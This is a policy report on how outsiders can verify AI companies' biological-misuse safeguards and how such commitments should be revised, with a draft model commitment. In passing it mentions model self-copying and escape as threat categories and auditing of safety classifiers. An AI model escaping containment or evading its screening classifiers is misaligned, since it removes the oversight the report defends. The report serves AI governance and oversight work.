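Even when a company gives an outsider full access, redactions can make the outsider's work harder for others to check. In November METR published a separate study of the pace of Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons included commercial secrecy and the danger of helping others speed up. For biological safeguards, a company could let the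 reviewer state whether each redaction protects the public or the business.

Test makers need secrecy too. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores on its private tests and withholds the answers, so developers cannot train a model to do well on particular questions. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but outsiders have to rely on SecureBio's judgement about the questions.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, but an evaluator without such an interest may still soften a report because it wants to be invited back. A public body that selected the evaluators and charged the companies for the evaluations would remove much of that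 pressure. Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must submit safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

Few people know enough about both biological weapons and AI to check these commitments. SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test and now reviews Anthropic's biological chapter, and two of its staff helped write STREAM. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these organisations makes a mistake, it may repeat it across several companies, and few others are qualified to notice. The companies also recruit from the same small group of specialists. Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that they are hiring people who would previously have worked for defence ministries or international security bodies.

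### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors can check a state's declarations partly by counting material. They take the opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there. If a plant began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have 90. If inspectors find only 82, someone has to explain the missing 8 kilograms, which is roughly the International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark for a single bomb.

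Outsiders cannot count an AI model's abilities in this way. Its score depends on how well testers question it and what tools they provide, and later training or better tools may give it new abilities. Counting also would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched.

Inspectors could, however, apply a similar method to safeguards. A company could compare the number of answers its models produced over a given period with the number screened by the biological classifiers plus the number covered by approved exemptions. Any difference would show that some answers had gone unscreened without an exemption. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, such a count could have revealed the gap even without the missing logs, provided the company counted the answers on a separate system. The count would not show how well the classifiers worked, but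 an auditor could run it without reading dangerous questions or customers' conversations.

Nuclear inspectors work under agreements with states, while AI evaluators mostly depend on a company's invitation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

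Sofi notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and a legally backed verification system, but cannot require an AI company to submit its tests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Sofi proposes legally requiring AI companies to submit weapons-related evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. For biology, governments would first have to create such a body or give an existing institute the necessary powers.

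## When and how a commitment should be revised

Outside checks can show whether a developer is keeping its promise on biological misuse, but the developer can still rewrite the promise. Governments and companies have often rewritten their promises, usually without warning the people who relied on the old wording.

| Revision | Reason given | Who decided | Notice | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
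| The United States renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Unpredictable effects | President Nixon | None | Stricter |
| Britain gives up its right to retaliate in kind with biological weapons, 1991 | Probably the conflict with its promise never to possess them | The government | None known | Stricter |
| The United States rewrites its nuclear assurance, 2010 | End of the Warsaw Pact; rapid progress in biotechnology | The administration | None | Mixed: one exception removed, a compliance condition and a reservation added |
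| The United States widens the reservation, 2018 | Other technologies might also allow strategic attacks | The administration | None | Looser |
| Anthropic drops its sixfold buffer and doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | Immature science; frequent tests crowded out better ones | The company | None | Looser |
| OpenAI replaces its "medium" limit on releases and adds a competitor clause, April 2025 | More experience, faster releases, more developers | The company | None | Mostly looser |
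| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | The danger comes mainly from jailbreaks, not theft | The company | None | Looser |
| Anthropic drops its general duty to pause, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests; rivals might carry on regardless | The company | None | Looser, with new duties to report |
| Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | A better match with the threat | The company | None | Mixed |
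| The United States replaces its gene synthesis framework, November 2026 | The old one lacked enforcement | The government | About 11 months before full effect | Stricter |

In every case except gene synthesis, the party that made the promise also decided to change it, and no such party is known to have given notice. In the gene synthesis case, the government was changing other people's duties.

The table leaves out smaller changes, some of them stricter, so it does not show that companies only loosen their promises. But in three of Anthropic's four cases, the company faced or expected a more demanding duty under the old text. Anthropic therefore had an interest in making the revisions, though they may still have been right.

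### Four grounds for revision

New evidence about a model's capabilities usually requires the developer to reassess the model without rewriting the commitment. If a better test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can lower the model's rating and leave the threshold alone. The commitment's text has to change only if it prescribes a method that doesn't work, as Anthropic concluded about its buffer. The company also found that testing every three months led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, according to the changelog in its current policy.

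When a developer corrects its account of a threat, it should also change what it tests for. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had described did not require them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating nuclear weapons as a main risk category, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get.

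This ground is the easiest to abuse, because a company can reinterpret a threat without learning anything new. Anthropic gave a one-line reason for its May 2026 rewording and did not mention any new finding. A developer that relies on this ground should explain what it has learned since it wrote the old text.

Changes in outside defences affect how much harm a model's advice can do. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky acknowledged that tight enough controls on materials such as synthetic DNA could make a weapon infeasible even with expert advice. The American reservation of 2010 also took defences into account. Defences can also get worse, for example if a screening programme loses its funding, so a change in them can justify stricter safeguards too.

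A change in rivals' conduct affects how much a developer can achieve by restricting its model, but not what the model can do. Anthropic has increasingly relied on rivals' conduct as a ground for revision. According to GovAI, a footnote in the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. GovAI therefore considers all of the old commitments conditional in principle.

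When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it cited the danger of pausing while careless rivals continued, a situation that it said "has not yet arisen". It therefore based the revision on a prediction about its rivals. Such a prediction can justify preparing a revision, but it is a weak reason to adopt one, since the rivals may behave better than expected.

A developer's inability to meet a duty should not count as a fifth ground for revising it, because the promise to hold back a model exists for exactly that situation. Similarly, Anthropic says it will strive not to lower the nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap merely because it has failed to reach them, but its rules for changing the policy itself contain no such statement.

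### Criteria for a revision

Some of the following criteria have published precedents. METR's 2023 template said that changes should not be rushed or opaque, several companies publish lists of changes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic provide for some form of review. The rules on evidence for loosening, on models awaiting release and on irreversible acts appear in none of the frameworks discussed above. Those rules, and the combination of all seven criteria, are this report's own synthesis from the cases.

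#### Name the grounds in advance

If a developer lists in advance the reasons it might revise a commitment, others can tell when none of them applies. Each reason also needs some kind of measure, because without one it gives the developer as much freedom as the 2010 reservation gave the president.

But nobody can foresee every good reason to revise a commitment. Karnofsky warned that today's commitments might come to look ill-conceived or irrelevant, and that the worst risks might be ones nobody had yet analysed. Anthropic points out in *responsible scaling policy v3*, its announcement of the February rewrite, that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the original policy, whereas now they browse the web, run code and use computers.

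A developer can let any reason justify a stricter commitment but only listed reasons justify a looser one. If the developer discovers a new reason for loosening, it can propose adding that reason to the list, under the same procedure as any other loosening.

#### Require less evidence to tighten than to loosen

Tests are better at finding an ability than at ruling it out, because the testers may not have prompted the model in the right way. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use.

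Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model has a dangerous ability (all figures here are invented). Its test has a 60 percent chance of detecting the ability if it is present and a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm if it is absent. Safeguards would cost $50 million a year and, if the model has the ability, prevent $600 million a year in expected losses. They are therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is above about 8 percent (50 ÷ 600).

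| Evidence so far | Probability that the model has the ability | Are safeguards worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 percent | No |
| One positive result | 24 percent | Yes |
| One positive, then one negative | 12 percent | Yes |
| One positive, then two negatives | 6 percent | No |

The company needs one positive result to adopt the safeguards and two negative results to drop them, even though it applies the same 8 percent standard to both decisions. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If both negative results came from the same flawed method, the second would add little evidence.

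The figures also depend on rival models. If 80 percent of blocked misusers would switch to an equally useful model elsewhere, the safeguards would prevent only $120 million in expected losses. They would then be worthwhile only at a probability above about 42 percent, so one positive result would not justify them.

Under a rule like this, each alarm can add a safeguard that nobody later manages to remove. Scientists would bear much of the burden, through blocked questions and slow approvals. This risk is the main reason to also require regular reviews. In the meantime, developers can reduce the burden by making a filter more precise. If independent tests confirm that the new filter still stops the same dangerous requests, the developer has not weakened its commitment.

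#### Do not redraw a threshold while a model near it awaits release

Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold shortly before its judgement on Mythos 5, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had improved a bad definition or changed it to accommodate that model. A developer can avoid this doubt by keeping the old wording for any model already in training and applying the new wording to later ones.

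Large developers nearly always have a model in training, and they may discover that a definition is poor only when a model comes close to meeting it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its policy as models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. A complete freeze on revisions would keep such thresholds in place when their defects mattered most.

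Independent reviewers should be able to approve exceptions to the freeze on changing a commitment's wording. They could compare the model's results under the old and new wording and ask whether the developer would have wanted the change regardless of those results. The freeze should not apply to stricter wording, which a developer has little reason to adopt for its own convenience.

In 2025 OpenAI planned to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. This was a better order, but OpenAI did not follow it with Astra.

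#### Publish the old and new wording with reasons

Anthropic keeps a public page of its revisions. As of its May 2026 update, the page linked to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two revisions that changed the most. Complete rewrites are harder to mark up, but readers need more help following them.

Without a full comparison of the old and new policies, outsiders have to find the changes themselves. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a reader's analysis of the 2024 revision, pointed out that the old policy dealt with "containment", which was meant to cover both a model escaping and people stealing it, while the new policy dealt only with security. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes does not mention this. GovAI found that Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the February 2026 version without explaining why.

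OpenAI's 2025 revision shows that the reasons given for a change also need to be accurate. The company said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no operational part. Yet the earlier framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, allowed OpenAI to release only models with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below. Fortune (2025) reported the change as the end of a promise not to release anything above medium risk. This overstates the change, because the old score already accounted for safeguards. A highly capable model could qualify under the old rule if its safeguards were good enough, and much the same is true now. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by printing the two rules together and explaining the difference.

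Anthropic announced its February rewrite openly and lost some people's trust, while companies that had never promised to pause had nothing to retract. If developers lose enough trust by admitting changes, they will write vague promises that they never need to change. Critics can reduce this effect by judging a company on how strong its current promise is, as well as on whether the latest revision made it stronger or weaker.

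When publishing the reasons for a revision would reveal how to make a weapon, the developer can give those reasons to vetted reviewers and publish a general account. It should do both before a looser commitment takes effect. California lets a company wait up to 30 days afterwards.

#### Give the decision to someone without a stake in the release

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives and the board have the final say on policy changes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports, but its approval is not required for changes to the policy.

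A company can also reorganise the staff who advise on these decisions. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if OpenAI is right, employees whose positions depend on executives are not well placed to refuse when those executives want to revise a commitment.

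Outside reviewers are few, and many depend on developers for access. They might also be too cautious, since people would blame them for an epidemic but never learn of a treatment they delayed.

Because of these weaknesses, reviewers should have limited power. They should be able to block a loosening of the commitment but not impose a new safeguard, and they should have to respond within a set time. Anthropic's rules against reviewers with a financial interest in the company could apply to them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods in its terms for outside evaluators.

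Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals include independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. If Congress adopted such thresholds, a company could no longer lower them by rewriting its own policy. Some AI safety experts think his plan would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

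#### Review on a fixed date

A scheduled review gives people who want a safeguard removed a regular chance to make their case, and makes it harder for a company to time a revision around a product. Existing promises to review are looser than a fixed schedule. OpenAI reconsiders its categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. In 2025, Anthropic made a general commitment to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards.

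A fixed revision schedule can fit badly with how quickly AI changes. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 within 134 days, or one revision about every five weeks. Some of those revisions fixed ambiguities that readers had pointed out, and delaying them for months would have had no benefit. Anthropic's experience with three-month testing also suggests that frequent deadlines can reduce the quality of the work.

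A reasonable compromise would be to review the commitment every six months and allow urgent tightening and genuine corrections in between. If the reviewers and the developer cannot agree on new wording, the old wording should stand. Otherwise, the developer could escape its promise by prolonging the argument until the date had passed.

#### Allow no irreversible act under a contested revision

A company can restore a classifier it was wrong to weaken, but it cannot recall published weights. A developer should therefore not publish weights under a revised rule while a qualified reviewer or regulator still objects to the revision. This may be the most important criterion for makers of biological design tools, who often publish their weights.

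Delay can also do irreversible harm. If an open model could help find a treatment during an epidemic, patients would die while experts argued. An objector could use the rule as a permanent veto. Objectors should therefore have to give written reasons, and an objection should expire unless an independent reviewer upholds it. In an outbreak, the developer could give vetted laboratories access to the model while the dispute continued.

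### The case for flexibility

The best argument for easy revision is that early thresholds were often poorly drawn. In 2024, Karnofsky described work on such commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected some tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic's abandoned threshold for self-copying models suggests he was right. A company that kept it would have spent money on safeguards its own analysis no longer supported.

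Rigid promises also encourage evasion, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's staff suggests. Anthropic concluded from the lapses in its first year under the policy that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

GovAI describes three options that Anthropic had in February 2026: keep the duty to pause and actually pause, keep the duty and use its escape clause, or drop the duty and explain why. GovAI preferred the last option because it considered honesty about constraints better than a promise the company would not keep. It also worried that other developers would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

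Anthropic could also have kept the duty to pause and adopted a demanding procedure for changing it. Under the criteria above, it could have replaced the sixfold buffer fairly easily, by showing independent reviewers that nobody could calculate one. Dropping the duty itself would have been much harder, because ambiguous tests are a reason for caution and rivals had not behaved as feared.

If the company still found the commitment intolerable, it would need an honest way to withdraw. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw after giving three months' notice and an explanation. A right to withdraw makes a commitment less absolute but allows its other terms to be strict. It also separates correcting a commitment from giving it up, a distinction the company might prefer to blur.

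### A model commitment

The following draft applies the criteria to a language model. Its trigger comes from Karnofsky's example, with a few changes. The notice and review periods are suggestions.

1. The duties in clause 2 apply once the developer cannot rule out that a model, without safeguards, would give a determined person at least a 10 percent chance of making and releasing a biological weapon capable of harm on the scale of Covid-19. The person has a college education, no specialist experience, $50,000 and six months, and faces the outside controls in force when the developer adopted this commitment.
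2. The developer will offer the model only with safeguards that independent testers cannot reliably defeat. It will protect the weights against terrorist groups and will not publish them. If it cannot do all this, it will withhold the model.
3. The developer may loosen this commitment only because of new evidence on capability, a corrected account of the threat, a change in outside defences or a change in rivals' conduct. It may tighten the commitment for any reason, with immediate effect.
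4. To loosen the commitment, the developer needs two independent lines of evidence and the approval of reviewers with no financial interest in its releases. It will give 90 days' public notice, with the old and new wording side by side and its reasons.
5. A model already in training stays under the old wording unless the reviewers agree that the old wording misdescribes the danger.
6. A rival's conduct can justify weaker safeguards only if the reviewers confirm that the same kind of misuser can already get comparable help from the rival's model, and that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It cannot justify publishing the weights.
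7. The developer and the reviewers will reconsider the commitment every six months. The existing wording stands unless they agree to change it.
8. If a reviewer or regulator objects to a revision in writing, the developer will take no irreversible step under it for 90 days, or for longer if an independent reviewer upholds the objection.
9. The developer may withdraw from the whole commitment after six months' public notice, with reasons. Clauses 3 to 9 can be loosened only by the procedure in clause 4.

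Clause 1 needs to refer to existing outside controls because the trigger is a person's overall chance of success. Without that reference, any new control on laboratory supplies could take a model below the threshold, and the developer could drop its safeguards without revising the commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly use fixed dates when they compare their models with older tools.

The draft leaves open who appoints the reviewers. A company that chose them alone could look for lenient ones, so a public body or a trust like Anthropic's should at least have to approve the choice. The draft is also not enforceable on its own. In California, a large developer could make it enforceable by including it in the framework that the law requires the developer to follow.

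### The draft in four situations

#### A trial finds no uplift

Suppose that novices with the model do no better at laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The developer may not loosen its commitment on this result alone, because clause 4 requires a second line of evidence. The result also does not settle clause 1, which concerns a person's total chance of success rather than the difference between two groups.

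The number of successes is more useful. In a group of 77, three or fewer successes would rule out a true success rate of 10 percent at the conventional one-sided 5 percent level. Four successes would not rule it out, and that is how many people with AI models finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. A group of 29 would be enough to rule out that rate if everyone failed (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047).

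Reviewers would still have to judge how closely the harmless tasks resembled an attack and whether a result for one model is evidence about a newer one.

#### A rival publishes open weights of equal ability

If a rival releases a model that anyone can download, the developer can't respond by publishing its own weights, because clause 6 forbids it. It also can't weaken its filters until the reviewers have tested the rival's model. They can test it thoroughly because its weights are public, and they should remove its refusals first, as a determined misuser might.

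The developer has a stronger case for revising its commitment here than if a rival merely ran a chatbot with weak safeguards, because the added danger is probably permanent. If the reviewers find that nearly all blocked misusers would switch to the rival's model and do equally well, the developer's safeguards prevent little harm, and the reviewers could reasonably let the developer drop the most expensive ones.

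The reviewers would have to estimate how many people would switch, and experienced scientists are probably more likely to switch than impulsive novices. They might therefore loosen the restrictions on advanced questions but keep those on step-by-step help for beginners. That would be odd if the advanced questions were more dangerous, so the reviewers would also have to consider what kind of weapon each group could make.

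If the two models really were equal, publishing a second set of open weights might add almost no risk and could help honest researchers. The draft still bans this because the reviewers might be wrong about the models being equal, and the developer could not correct the mistake after publishing the weights.

#### Gene synthesis screening becomes compulsory

A new law would not take the model below the threshold, because clause 1 fixes the outside controls as they stood at an earlier date. The developer could propose a revision by arguing that outside defences had improved. The vote in Congress would not be enough evidence of this, so the developer would also need to show, for example with results from test purchases, that suppliers were following the law and catching dangerous orders.

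Reviewers would then have to decide which safeguards the screening could replace. It could most likely replace filters on work that depends on ordered DNA, but not filters on evading the screening or obtaining a pathogen by other means. The law might also work well against novices but poorly against people with their own equipment.

If Congress later repealed the law, clause 3 would let the developer restore the old safeguards at once, but nothing in the draft would require it to. A careful reviewer would approve the original loosening only on condition that the developer restore the safeguards if the screening stopped or failed.

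#### The next model will cross the threshold as written

If a model in training is likely to cross the threshold, the old wording applies, and the developer must have the safeguards ready or withhold the model. The developer may propose better wording for later models. If it gave notice of withdrawal, its duties would still last another six months.

Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. OpenAI declared Astra Critical without first changing the definition, and still released the model. A company can therefore declare that a model has crossed a threshold without having to give up the product, at least when it can build protections that it considers adequate.

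The hard case is when a developer sincerely believes the wording is wrong. Suppose its model reaches the 10 percent chance only for a pathogen against which most countries stock an effective vaccine. The model would arguably have crossed the threshold as written, since an attack could still cause great harm somewhere, but the danger would be smaller than the drafters had in mind. The reviewers could agree to an exception under clause 5, but they would have to judge whether the vaccine would reach people in time and whether the model could help with a modified version that the vaccine would not stop.

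The draft makes a developer persuade someone else before it revises a commitment, because a commitment that binds a developer only when it agrees would not protect anyone when the developer is mistaken. If the other party refused, the developer would lose sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, even though it might be right about the pathogen.
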